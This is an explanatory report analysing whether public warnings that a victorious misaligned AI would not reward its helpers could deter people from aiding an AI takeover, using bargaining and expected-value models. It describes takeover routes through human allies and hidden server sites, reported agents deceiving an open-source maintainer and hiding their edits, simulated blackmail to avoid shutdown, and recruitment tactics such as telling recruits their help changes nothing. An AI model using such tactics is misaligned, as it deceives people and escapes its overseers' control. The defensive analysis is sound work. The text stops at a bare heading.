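# Warning people that a misaligned AI would not reward its human helpers: would it deter recruits?

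## Human helpers of a misaligned AI and the idea of warning them

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that such an AI, or a group of them, could gain effectively all power over human institutions, which they call a takeover. The AI might need people's help to take over, and might promise them wealth, safety or status afterward in return. One proposed defense is to warn the public in advance that nobody could force the AI to keep its promises after a takeover, so nobody should count on the reward.

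Suppose a night-shift technician at a data center gets a message from an AI system running on the building's machines. The AI asks the technician to connect a cable to a rack that the company deliberately keeps off the network, and to tell nobody. The job takes a minute, and in exchange the AI offers a fortune "after we win". The technician does not share the AI's aims, faces no threat, and has a fair idea of what the cable is for. The only reason to agree is the money, which will arrive only if the AI wins and then chooses to pay. In this report, a recruit is anyone an AI approaches for help in this way, whether or not they agree.

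### Why an AI would need people

An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, gives the example of an AI that ends up with the goal of making paperclips and might rebel against human control to pursue it. Such an AI would still be software, so it could write to the technician but could not walk over to the rack, sign a lease or pass a badge check. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent (a system that acts toward a goal with little supervision) can get around this by hiring people. A hired person can handle objects, drive a car and even smell things on its behalf.

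Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* explains more specifically why AIs attempting a takeover would need human helpers. It assumes AIs that are no smarter than people but number in the hundreds of millions or more. If people understood the danger in time, they could attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore want a site of their own, and a human ally could buy the land and rent the servers. The site would officially belong to a person, so the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong. Allies with authority, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, could help in other ways. The essay lists several ways AIs could win allies, including manipulation, deception, threats and "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs are in charge.

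The same essay also describes routes that need few or no human allies. AIs might hide their activity on a company's own servers, or use drones and robots that people had already given them control of. A warning to human helpers therefore closes only one of several routes, and it matters most while AIs still need people for access, approval and physical work.

It is already easy for an AI agent to hire strangers for small jobs. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low, and paid a person to bring more. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 ads that were publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20. The median pay was $25 per worker,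 and the ads had drawn 50,953 applications. Ninety-nine of the ads (32.7%) were posted through software interfaces rather than the web page. This does not prove that an AI wrote them, since a person can hold the access key. But workers could not rule out an AI, because the site labeled the poster "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 of these. Some ads asked for fake accounts or for someone to pose as another person. One of the two researchers did a harmless job, following an Instagram page, and submitted proof but received neither an acceptance nor a payment.

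### Four kinds of helper

The technician's deal is different from being paid cash for an errand, and people might also help an AI for reasons unrelated to pay. If the technician agrees, they are an opportunistic helper, someone who knowingly helps the AI because they expect a personal reward, rather than out of conviction or fear or because they were deceived. The warning is aimed only at opportunistic helpers.

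A believer wants the AI to win, or cares about it as one might care about a friend, and would help without a reward, so a warning that the AI won't give one is no reason for them to refuse. Krook recounts a similar case from England. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and assured him that he could do it. Police later arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Chail was not recruited, since the plan was his own, but he acted without being offered anything.

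Krook writes mainly about deceived helpers, who do not know what their work serves. In his scenarios, an AI agent hires people through freelance sites and gives each a harmless-looking part of a crime. Their legal guilt depends largely on what they knew. A courier who thinks the client is an ordinary customer does not know of any promise from an AI, and so has none to doubt.

Coerced helpers act from fear. The legal research group LawAI discusses simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which models facing shutdown or replacement resorted to blackmail. An engineer who wants a secret kept will not care whether the AI rewards its helpers. But a threat to punish people only after the AI's victory has the same weakness as a promise of reward, because by then the AI may have nothing to gain from hurting those who refused.

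Real recruits will have a mix of these motives. The technician might be in debt, flattered by the attention and half persuaded that the AI would run things better. The warning can weaken only the hope of reward, so other defenses have to address the other motives.

An AI agent has already tried to get a real person's help by deception. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), 10 of 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges with seven models included actions outside the permitted scope. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the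 people who decide which changes go in, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

AISI gives serious caveats, including that it had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and that in some runs a faulty set-up led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that the people were real. The agent was also trying to finish an assigned task, which is very different from attempting a takeover. More important for the warning, the agent deceived the maintainer and offered no reward. The only offer of collaboration that AISI describes went to other AI agents working on the same challenge. The incident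 therefore supports the general premise that an agent may try to manipulate a human who stands between it and its goal, but it is not evidence that an agent would try to strike a bargain.

### How many people would say yes

Nobody knows how many people would take the technician's deal. The most direct attempt to find out is a survey of only thirty people, which is already old for this field. It appears in a footnote to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe to deploy. Five respondents (17%) said they would not report the misaligned behavior of an AI that threatened to make them suffer later. Two (7%) said they would break into a company's offices and help steal a thumb drive for a powerful misaligned AI.

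With so few respondents, the sampling error is very large, with standard 95% intervals of about 1% to 22% for the theft and about 6% to 35% for keeping silent. People can also claim loyalty or villainy in a survey without consequences. More importantly, the question about silence involves a threat, so it concerns coerced helpers, and the footnote mentions no reward for the theft. The survey is therefore close to useless as a measure of opportunism, though it does suggest that some people may be willing to help.

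In the passage the footnote belongs to, however, Clymer and colleagues argue that most people would be hard to bribe, because a person who helps AI systems seize control risks losing their life or basic freedoms. This reason is nearly the same as the warning, but their prediction assumes that the person offered the bribe already sees the danger. A technician who has never thought about AI takeovers might see only an odd request and a large sum of money.

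There appears to be no larger published survey on the same question, though bigger studies cover related ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments, run under Google DeepMind's ethics review, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They tested whether interacting with a model changed people's beliefs and behavior on public policy, finance and health, compared with reading static information cards. The results are relevant to people whom an AI manipulates, but hardly to people who help one knowingly. Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 about handing power to AI. Beliefnet reports that 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, and 35% supported giving one control of the world's largest militaries. Support for an official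 handover is weak evidence of who would betray an employer for a private fortune, though some of these respondents might help an AI out of conviction.

A misaligned AI could find enough help even if only a small share of people were willing. Suppose 7% of suitable recruits would help, each decides independently, and the AI can quietly ask thirty of them. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.93³⁰, or about 89%. A warning that halved the willing share would lower that chance only to about 66%.

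The result changes a great deal if people who refuse also report the approach. If the survey's figures are right, 7 out of 100 people would help, 83 would report the approach and 10 would keep quiet. If a single report ends the search, the AI then has a 7/(7 + 83) chance, or just under 8%, of finding a helper before anyone reports it. The exact figures shouldn't carry weight, but they give a reason to care about what the technician does after refusing. A warning that produced only silent refusals would be much less useful than one that also led people to call security.

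### The promise and the warning

A promise is credible if the listener has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it. If the data center promises the technician a bonus, the technician can sue for it, and an employer that cheats its staff will find it harder to hire. The AI's offer lacks these supports because the technician has to connect the cable before being paid. If the plan then works, the AI controls the courts that would hear a complaint and the banks that would move the money, and it already has everything it wanted from the technician. Paying would use some of its resources, though perhaps very few, and the technician could not punish it for refusing.

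Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later be free to break it and gain by doing so. Even an AI that sincerely meant to keep its promise would face this problem, since the technician cannot tell it apart from one that did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, while others think a victorious AI might have its own reasons to keep its promise.

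The warning is a public message that a misaligned AI cannot credibly promise to reward its human helpers after it wins. This is a narrower claim than "the AI will kill you too", because the AI might still reward them, but its promise is not a good reason to expect that. Governments run similar campaigns against recruiters for foreign spy services and armed groups.

The warning will stop the technician from helping the AI only if five conditions hold. The warning has to be true. The technician has to have heard it before the offer comes, because the AI chooses when to make the offer. The technician also has to believe it, which may be hard if it comes from an AI company with interests of its own, and harder still when a fortune depends on whether it is true. That belief then has to outweigh other reasons to accept, such as debts, a grudge against the employer, or money that the AI sends up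 front. Finally, the AI must be unable to undo the warning's effect, even though it can talk to the technician in private for as long as it likes and the people who wrote the warning won't be there.

Each step in such a chain reduces the number of people deterred. Of 100 technicians who would otherwise have accepted the AI's offer, 60 might hear the warning, 30 might believe it, and 15 might refuse because of it, even before the AI starts to argue back. The truth of the warning is a different kind of step because it is the same for every listener. If a victorious AI would in fact have good reason to pay its helpers, a campaign that succeeded at every later step would have persuaded people of something false.

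## Is the warning true? Whether a victorious AI would have reason to pay

Suppose the technician connects the cable, the AI wins, and the time comes to pay. The case for expecting nothing rests on four premises:

1. The technician has nothing left to offer.
2. Nobody can punish the AI for breaking its promise.
3. The AI does not value keeping promises for its own sake.
4. At the time of the offer, the technician could not tell an AI that would keep its word from one that would not.

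Some AIs might value keeping their word, so it matters that the technician doesn't know which ones do. An honest AI is a good partner only for someone who can identify it or has reason to think that most AIs are honest.

### Leverage before and after the victory

An AI that cares nothing for people might still share with them because it needs them or because they can hurt it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a simple bargaining model of these two kinds of leverage. People get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI keeps the rest, 1 − x. The AI turns each unit it keeps into κ units of whatever it wants, so κ measures its capability. It reaches that rate only if people get enough to keep working and maintain the infrastructure the AI uses. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ of the full rate. θ ranges from 0, where the AI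 depends on people completely, to 1, where it does not need them.

An AI that takes everything ends up with κθ, while one that leaves people a share x, large enough to keep them working, ends up with κ(1 − x). Sharing is better for the AI only if κ(1 − x) > κθ, which simplifies to x < 1 − θ. Capability (κ) cancels out, so only the AI's dependence on people matters. A selfish AI that could manage 90% as well without people would give up at most 10% of the resources to keep them, and one that could manage just as well alone would give up nothing.

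The limit rises if people can do damage when bargaining fails. Mohseni writes γ for that damage, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce, and the condition becomes x < 1 − θ + γ. If the AI no longer needs anyone, γ is all the leverage people have. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that γ shrinks as AIs become more capable, since the same amount of sabotage would reduce a more productive AI's output by a smaller fraction.

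The model concerns whole populations, so applying it to one technician requires further assumptions. The AI must need the technician only for the cable, so that it no longer needs the technician once the job is done. The technician must be unable to hurt the AI afterward, and the AI must not care about the technician. Nobody whose help the AI still needs can be watching how it treats its earlier helpers.

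That last assumption is the weakest. An AI could control every government while still relying on people to run power stations and chip factories. While it did, it would have some reason to let those workers see it keep its promises. But it might be able to hide broken promises or fake the rewards, and the reason would disappear once machines did the work.

Even people the AI still needs may get very little. Mohseni proves that if the AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have if bargaining failed. However badly the AI needs the input, the groups undercut one another. For example, if thirty technicians have the badge needed to reach and connect a cable, each competes with twenty-nine others.

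A technician with sole access is in a stronger position. In one of Mohseni's worked examples, a small group controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, and the group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. But the technician's control over the rack ends once the cable is plugged in. The technician might use it to get something beforehand, but cannot use it to guarantee a payment due after the victory.

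### Who could enforce the bargain

The technician could not sue an AI that controls the courts, but something other than people might be able to enforce the law. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that trading with people becomes more attractive than fighting them. Mohseni replies that such rights support trade only while future trade is worth more to the AI than cheating. Once people had lost all their leverage, laws could protect them only if something else enforced those laws. The enforcer would be either another AI, in which case the outcome would depend on whether that AI cared about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

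If several AIs took over, the others could in principle make one that broke its promise keep it, but they would need a reason to do so. In the comments on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter objects that the argument assumes a single AI in charge of the world. Another replies that several AIs could divide everything among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Having several powerful AIs therefore helps the technician only if at least one of them cares about claims like the technician's, or if the AIs find it useful to enforce every contract, including those with people.

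The lack of enforcement can hurt the AI too. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people can either halt the AI's growth after the first period and keep their current terms, or bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt whenever they expect the later terms to be worse for them, even if some other division would have left both sides better off. If the AI could credibly promise that division, they would let it grow. Similarly, an AI willing to trade a fortune for a cable may fail to get the cable because it cannot prove that it would pay.

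Such an AI might try escrow, hostages, staged payment or verified changes to its goals. Mohseni cautions that these arrangements have to bind an AI that may later outthink the people enforcing them, so they are most likely to work if people set them up while they still have leverage.

### Whether an AI would value its word

Many people repay debts that nobody could collect, but Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, doubt that an AI would. They discuss a much larger bargain than the technician's, in which humanity lets a young AI grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In return, the AI uses a good part of the universe's resources to create a future that people would consider wonderful. They expect the superintelligence to break the deal.

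Yudkowsky and Soares trace human honor to a shortcut in evolution. A reputation for keeping promises helps people who deal with each other repeatedly, but the benefits lie far in the future, so natural selection had trouble producing humans who keep their word only when their reputation is at stake. It was easier to produce a general distaste for lying and cheating, which also operates when cheating would be advantageous. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same shortcut is unlikely to emerge from gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train AIs by repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. An AI could learn to keep promises when that is useful without acquiring any wish to keep them when it is not.

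Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI specifically to keep deals would not ensure that it kept them. Evolution shaped human tastes in ways that once favored survival and reproduction, but people ended up loving ice cream, which does little for either. They expect a trained preference for promise-keeping to end up equally far from its purpose once the AI becomes very capable.

This premise is a forecast about minds that nobody has built yet, and it has the least support of the four. Developers train today's models on human writing, much of it about obligation and trust, and then train them further to behave decently. Some of the effects of that training could last. A commenter named Paul, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that preferences form in messy ways and that most minds probably do not have simple ones. If so, it is hard to be confident that an AI would place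 no value on keeping its word.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They think weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has made them talk like honorable humans and that talk still governs much of their behavior. But they object that the AI that makes the promise may differ from the AI that has to keep it. Few adults feel bound by what they promised at four, even if they were sincere at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares advise caution with this analogy, but it fits the technician's situation well. The system that writes to the technician tonight might be sincere, but the system that ends up in power could be a much more capable successor that considers the old promise foolish.

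Competition between versions of an AI could also select against honesty. Mohseni considers AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Variants that leave people nothing will displace those that leave them a share, unless the expected penalty for taking everything is at least as large as that share. One technician's fortune would be a tiny share, so the pressure to default would be tiny and a very small penalty would cancel it. But once people have lost their leverage, only the AIs themselves could impose even that penalty.

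### Telling an honest AI from a dishonest one

Yudkowsky and Soares compare judging an AI's promise to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The salesman knows whether his car works, insists that it does, and asks $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell breaks even on average if 80% of the cars offered at that price work. If fewer work, buyers should walk away, and honest salesmen lose their sales along with dishonest ones.

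Yudkowsky and Soares imagine clever car salesmen who can see which customers know nothing about cars. They sell sound cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. An AI might likewise keep its deals with anyone able to detect a cheat, and break them with people, who cannot. A technician who would connect the cable for any AI with a good story gives this AI no reason to be one that keeps its promises, because it gets the cable connected either way.

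Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with work on programs that can read each other's code. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. A past promise can therefore bind a future action if each side can inspect how the other makes decisions. Two superintelligences might be able to do this, but a person cannot. Examining the AI that made the offer would also not be enough for the technician, because whatever that AI later becomes will decide whether to pay.

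The AI could offer tools for checking its honesty. But the technician can't tell whether the tools work, and an AI clever enough to build good ones may be clever enough to build convincing fakes. The FairBot result also weakens the hope that a victorious AI would keep its promises to people so that other AIs would trust it. If AIs can inspect one another directly, they have less need to judge each other by how they treated their human helpers.

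None of this by itself makes the promise worthless. A buyer who can't tell good used cars from bad ones should value each at the average, so if nine in ten worked, paying $8,000 without an inspection would be a sensible gamble. The technician can't work out a similar average for AIs' promises, because no AI has yet won a takeover and then either paid its helpers or cheated them.

### The argument for siding with the AIs

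In an online debate over whether AI systems would side with one another or with humanity, one participant described a situation in which trusting the AIs seems reasonable. Someone lives under an oppressive alien species that is building AI and coordinates about as well as humanity does now. Individual aliens might sincerely want to repay that person for helping them, but their society would probably fail to do it. The AIs would be better at keeping promises and at steering the future toward what they wanted. In that situation, the participant would therefore side with the AIs and expect a fair chance of getting something in return.

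The argument has some force, because a promise can fail through incompetence as well as bad faith, and a victorious AI could easily find the technician and would have the means to pay. But the technician has more to lose than the aliens' victim, who is already oppressed. The technician has a job, a life and presumably people to protect. Competence also makes an AI better at whatever it wants to do, including cheating, so the argument works only if there is some reason to think the AI would want to pay.

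One reply in the same debate goes further. It argues that if AIs can reliably repay the people who help them, ordinary trade should work too. AIs could then sell their labor, own property and gain influence lawfully, without a takeover. An AI that people could trust to honor its bargains would therefore have less reason to seek a secret one, which gives a recruit some reason to doubt that a secret offer will be honored.

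The other reply is that, early on, a recruit would find it hard to tell an AI that wants all the power from one that would settle for a moderate share. The participant who made this point pictured an ageless sociopath who can make copies of itself and is gathering wealth and influence. It would keep its small promises as long as others could punish it, so its good record would be weak evidence of what it would do once they no longer could. If the AI has paid the technician promptly for ten harmless errands, the technician has learned only that it pays while it still needs something.

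### Sparing people and paying helpers

Another argument is that a victorious AI might treat people better than pessimists expect, because treating them decently would take so few of its resources. Soares gives the pessimistic case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI would use the energy in living things and sunlight for its own purposes, and it would have a motive to remove people before they built a rival superintelligence. It would not keep them as trading partners once it could rearrange their matter into better partners. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived and which survive largely because some humans enjoy having them around.

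In a reply, Paul estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI perhaps one part in a billion to one part in a trillion of its eventual resources, so even a very slight preference for letting people live would be enough for it to spare them. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people readily spend far more on goals they barely care about. Soares answers that the post is about an AI that doesn't care at all, and that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that survives its becoming much more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

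Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average across the possible outcomes. The chance of literal extinction comes out at about 25%. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but the steps are clear enough to follow:

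- Industrial expansion by the AIs could make the Earth unlivable. Keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, at a cost of well under a billionth of the AIs' long-run resources.
- Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that something defeats a slight motive at about 20%. The something might be impatience, a race between AIs or simple neglect. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.
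- After some adjustments, such as the chance of a much stronger motive, the risk that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people comes to about 25%, including a 15% risk of extinction.
- The fighting itself could kill many more, and a few AIs might actively want people dead. Adding these dangers brings extinction to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases about 35% of people die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and makes the total about 50%.

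A commenter on the same notes shares much of the reasoning but gives at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would have even a small reason to keep people around. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that the AI could someday trade with aliens who want humans to survive. The gap between 85% and 10–15% suggests how little anyone knows about the question.

Even if Greenblatt is right, the technician has no reason to connect the cable, because an AI that spares people in general would also spare those who refused to help it. To reward the technician, the AI would need a further motive to treat helpers differently from everyone else. It might value keeping its word, feel something like gratitude, or still want allies. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people might help an AI retain human allies for a transitional period. That would be a reason to treat helpers well for a while, but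 not to make them rich for life.

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes cases in which AIs gain power by paying or trading with people and then largely keep those deals. The fatality estimate therefore covers only worlds in which AIs did not win that way, and a recruit cannot use it to judge how often an AI that makes promises would keep them.

The recruit's prospects are better in one respect, because rewarding one person takes few of the AI's resources. In Mohseni's model, α measures how much weight the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal. To leave people a share x that brings them a benefit b, a fully independent AI needs an α of at least κx/(κx + b), where κx is the output it gives up. If the AI can always use more resources, this threshold approaches 1 as capability grows, so keeping all of humanity as well off as before takes nearly perfect alignment. Making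 one person rich takes a far smaller x. If the output the AI gives up is a billionth of the benefit to the technician, measured in the same units, an α of about a billionth is enough. This condition is mild, but the AI has to give that weight to this particular person or promise, and a general fondness for humanity would not meet it.

Promises that take very little to keep are also easy to neglect. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never pursue tiny priorities well when these are unrelated to their other work, because even a trivial task takes some attention. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but paying the technician would be about as small a priority as it could have.

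### How human victors treated their backers

History has examples of both betrayal and reward. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Europeans broke some of their treaties with Native Americans and drove tribes off the land once the tribes could no longer resist. In other cases a European faction mostly kept its deal, and some of those tribes still exist. In eighteenth-century Bengal, the British East India Company offered to back Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, as Nawab, or ruler. He got the title, but the Company soon became the effective ruler, so a helper can receive exactly what was promised and find that it has lost most of its value. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that many rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often victors betray their helpers, and they are imperfect guides to an AI. Human victors had a sense of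 honor, and they usually had rivals to fear and a continuing need for allies, so they may have been more likely to reward helpers than an AI would be. But keeping a treaty could mean giving up land that the victor badly wanted, while a fortune for one technician would cost a victorious AI almost nothing.

### What the warning can truthfully claim

A campaign could warn people that "the AI will betray you". This would be true only if the AI cared about neither its helpers nor its promises and had no further use for a reputation. Even a single AI that cared slightly about its promises would make it false. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the warning would be true of a superintelligence, and they may be right. But it depends on a forecast of the AI's motives, and people who have thought hard about those motives disagree widely.

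"You cannot know that it will pay, and you cannot make it pay" is much easier to defend than the claim that it will not pay. It remains true even if the AI making the offer is completely sincere, or if Greenblatt is right that most AIs would have some motive to keep people alive. Someone could refute it by finding a reliable way to predict an AI's future decisions from its present workings, or by keeping some means of punishing the AI after it had won, but a technician who receives such an offer alone has neither.

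What the warning claims affects whom it can deter. The defensible version leaves open an unknown chance of a very large reward, and some people would take that bet. How far a public message may simplify the claim is a separate dispute.

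## How the warning changes a recruit's calculation

Whether the technician should accept the offer depends on the chance that the AI would pay, the risks of connecting the cable, the chance that the AI would lose, and the chance that a court would then punish whoever helped it. An expected-value calculation combines these considerations and shows which of them the warning can change. Few people offered a fortune would do this calculation, but it shows what a selfish person would have to believe for the offer to be worth accepting.

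### The terms of the bet

Put every outcome on one scale of how much it matters to the technician, with 100 for life as it is now and 0 for death. The calculation uses these quantities:

- u is the advance payment, which the technician keeps whatever happens later.
- c is the cost of helping, including the effort, the worry and the risk of being caught in the act.
- p is the chance that the AI wins without the technician's help, and d is what the help adds to that chance.
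- R is the reward gap, meaning how much better a rewarded helper would fare than a non-helper if the AI won.
- q is the technician's belief, as a probability, that a victorious AI would deliver R.
- B is life if the AI loses, and V is life for an unrewarded person if it wins.
- f is the punishment a helper can expect if the AI loses.

A technician who refuses can expect pV + (1 − p)B. One who helps can expect u − c + (p + d)(V + qR) + (1 − p − d)(B − f). Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the expected gain from helping:

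G = u − c + (p + d)qR − d(B − V) − (1 − p − d)f

The term (p + d)qR is the reward multiplied by the chance that the AI wins, p + d, and the chance that it then delivers the reward, q. The term d(B − V) is what the technician loses by making a bad outcome slightly more likely, and the last term is the expected punishment. A purely selfish technician helps if G is above zero. The warning is meant to lower the technician's estimate of q.

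Research on revolutions offers a similar formula. In *Inspiring Regime Change*, Morris and Shadmehr (2019) multiply a citizen's reward for taking part by the chance that the regime falls, then subtract the cost of taking part. Their formula has no q because the rewards they study are psychological, such as the pleasure of having helped to make history, and nobody else can withhold them. A technician who would enjoy having been on the winning side could get that pleasure even from an AI that never paid anything, so the warning would not reduce it. But Morris and Shadmehr also point to civil wars, including those in Sierra Leone and Uganda, where material incentives did much to sustain rebel armies.

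### How much doubt is enough

Setting G to zero and solving for q gives the lowest belief at which helping pays:

q* = [c − u + d(B − V) + (1 − p − d)f] / [(p + d)R]

Take some invented numbers. There is no advance payment, helping costs 5, and the AI has a 60% chance of winning anyway, to which the cable adds one chance in ten thousand. Life is worth 100 if the AI loses and 20 if it wins and pays nothing, and the punishment is 20. If the reward gap is 100, then

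q* = (5 + 0.008 + 7.998) / (0.6001 × 100) ≈ 0.22

If a warning cuts the technician's belief that the AI would reward its helpers from 40% to 10%, an expected gain of 11 becomes an expected loss of 7, and the technician refuses. If the reward gap is 1,000, the belief needed to make helping worthwhile drops to about 2.2%, and the technician still expects a gain of 47 after the same warning.

| Reward gap R | Chance p that the AI wins anyway | Lowest q at which helping pays | Gain at q = 0.4 | Gain at q = 0.1 |
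|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.22 | +11 | −7 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.022 | +227 | +47 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.06 | +32 | +3.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | above 1 (never pays) | −13 | −19 |

Because q and R enter only as a product, an AI could make up for a fourfold fall in trust by making the reward four times as valuable to the recruit. The same arithmetic appears in proposals for humans to make deals with AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that an AI unsure whether people would keep their side of a deal would need more generous terms. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* likewise treats credibility and the gains from trade as factors that roughly multiply. A promiser who intends to keep its promise has to give up more to offer better terms, whereas an AI that intends to cheat can promise any amount, though an absurdly large promise may make the recruit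 suspicious and lower q.

It is unclear whether anyone would value a reward at 1,000 on this scale. The number measures how much the reward matters to the technician, so ten times the money does not make it ten times as large. A lottery can illustrate the scale. The technician gives up their present life, worth 100, for a chance of a rewarded life after a takeover, and otherwise gets an unrewarded life worth 20. If R is 100, the technician should enter only if the chance of the reward is above 80%, since 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100. If R is 1,000, a chance of just over 8% is enough. Someone with a tolerable job and a family would have to want the reward enough to accept a 92% chance of a life worth a fifth of their present one.

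Money alone probably can't be worth 1,000 points to most people. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds about the same satisfaction. If going from $10,000 to $10 million, about ten doublings, is worth 100 points, then 1,000 points would take a hundred doublings, far more money than exists. But the AI might promise other things, such as a cure for a dying child or several extra centuries of life. Some people might value those at 1,000 points, and a warning would fail to deter them if they still believed they had even a 3% chance of being rewarded.

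Recklessness lowers the threshold much as greed does. If the technician values the reward at only 100 but puts the cost of helping at 1 and the punishment at 2, perhaps because life is already going badly, the threshold is 0.03. Conversely, doubling the original punishment from 20 to 40 raises the threshold from 0.22 to 0.35, so a less persuasive warning would be enough to deter the technician. Laws against helping a misaligned AI and warnings about its promises reinforce each other, at least for recruits who think the AI might lose.

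### Recruits who think the AI will win

If the technician puts the AI's chance of winning, p, at 95%, the threshold for q falls to about 0.06, and a warning that lowers q to 0.1 no longer deters them. A higher p makes the reward more likely and the punishment less likely. With a reward gap of 100 and q at 0.1, helping becomes the better choice once p passes about 83%.

For a technician who has heard no warning (q = 0.4), helping stops being worthwhile once p, the AI's chance of winning, falls below about 42%. Below about 21%, it would not be worthwhile even if the AI were certain to keep its word. Persuading recruits that the AI will probably lose could therefore deter them without any argument about its honesty, provided that it probably will lose. A campaign that emphasized how unstoppable a superintelligence would be might make helping more attractive, which would offset some of the benefit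 of its message about promises.

People choosing sides in a coup face a similar decision, and some evidence suggests that they consider who is likely to win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed Ghanaian officers about coups they had joined or resisted. Most told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers had pushed them toward the side more likely to win.

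These are officers' accounts of their own past conduct, and Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In the German coup attempt of July 1944, by contrast, Orbach finds that ideology limited what officers would consider. Both the plotters and their opponents assumed that the army would not follow a coup while Hitler lived. Even so, some officers wavered while the plotters' claim that the whole army backed them was believable, and supporters began to desert once the radio announced that Hitler had survived.

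In Morris and Shadmehr's model of revolution, the citizens most confident of success do the most, forming a vanguard that works at the highest level the leader asks for. If an AI's recruits behaved the same way, its most active and valuable helpers would also have the lowest thresholds, and the warning would affect them least.

### One helper among many

In the worked numbers, the technician expects to lose 80 points if the AI wins and pays nothing. That loss adds only 0.008 points to the case for refusing, because one cable hardly affects whether the AI wins. *The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) used this reasoning to argue that private rewards and punishments decide who joins a revolution, since one person hardly affects whether it succeeds. A selfish recruit can therefore agree that a takeover would be terrible and still help cause it.

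The calculation changes if the AI needs this particular technician. If the total chance of victory with the technician's help stays at about 60%, but half of it depends on the cable, then p and d are both 0.3. The expected loss from making the takeover more likely rises from 0.008 to 24, and the threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.62. At q = 0.4, the technician would refuse even without a warning. Because recruits who suspect that their help matters have a selfish reason to refuse, an AI would benefit from telling each one that the takeover will happen with or without them, even when that is false.

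Concern for other people could have an even larger effect. In *Protest Puzzles*, Shadmehr shows why people might make sacrifices to join a revolt in a country so large that one person is very unlikely to change the outcome. As the population grows, each person's chance of making the difference shrinks, but the number of people who would benefit grows in the same proportion. If each citizen cares a little about every other, the two effects cancel and some citizens still take part.

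The same reasoning favors refusal for the technician. Suppose a takeover would make each of eight billion people 80 points worse off. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing it is then an expected loss of 64 million points. The technician's expected gain before the warning was 11 points, so the expected loss would cancel it if they gave each stranger's welfare about a six-millionth of the weight they give their own. Hardly anyone reasons this precisely about large numbers, and a recruit may not picture any victims. But an opportunistic helper who understands what the cable is for must either care almost nothing for others or avoid thinking about them. An appeal to conscience might deter some people whom an argument about broken promises would not.

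### Only the reward gap counts

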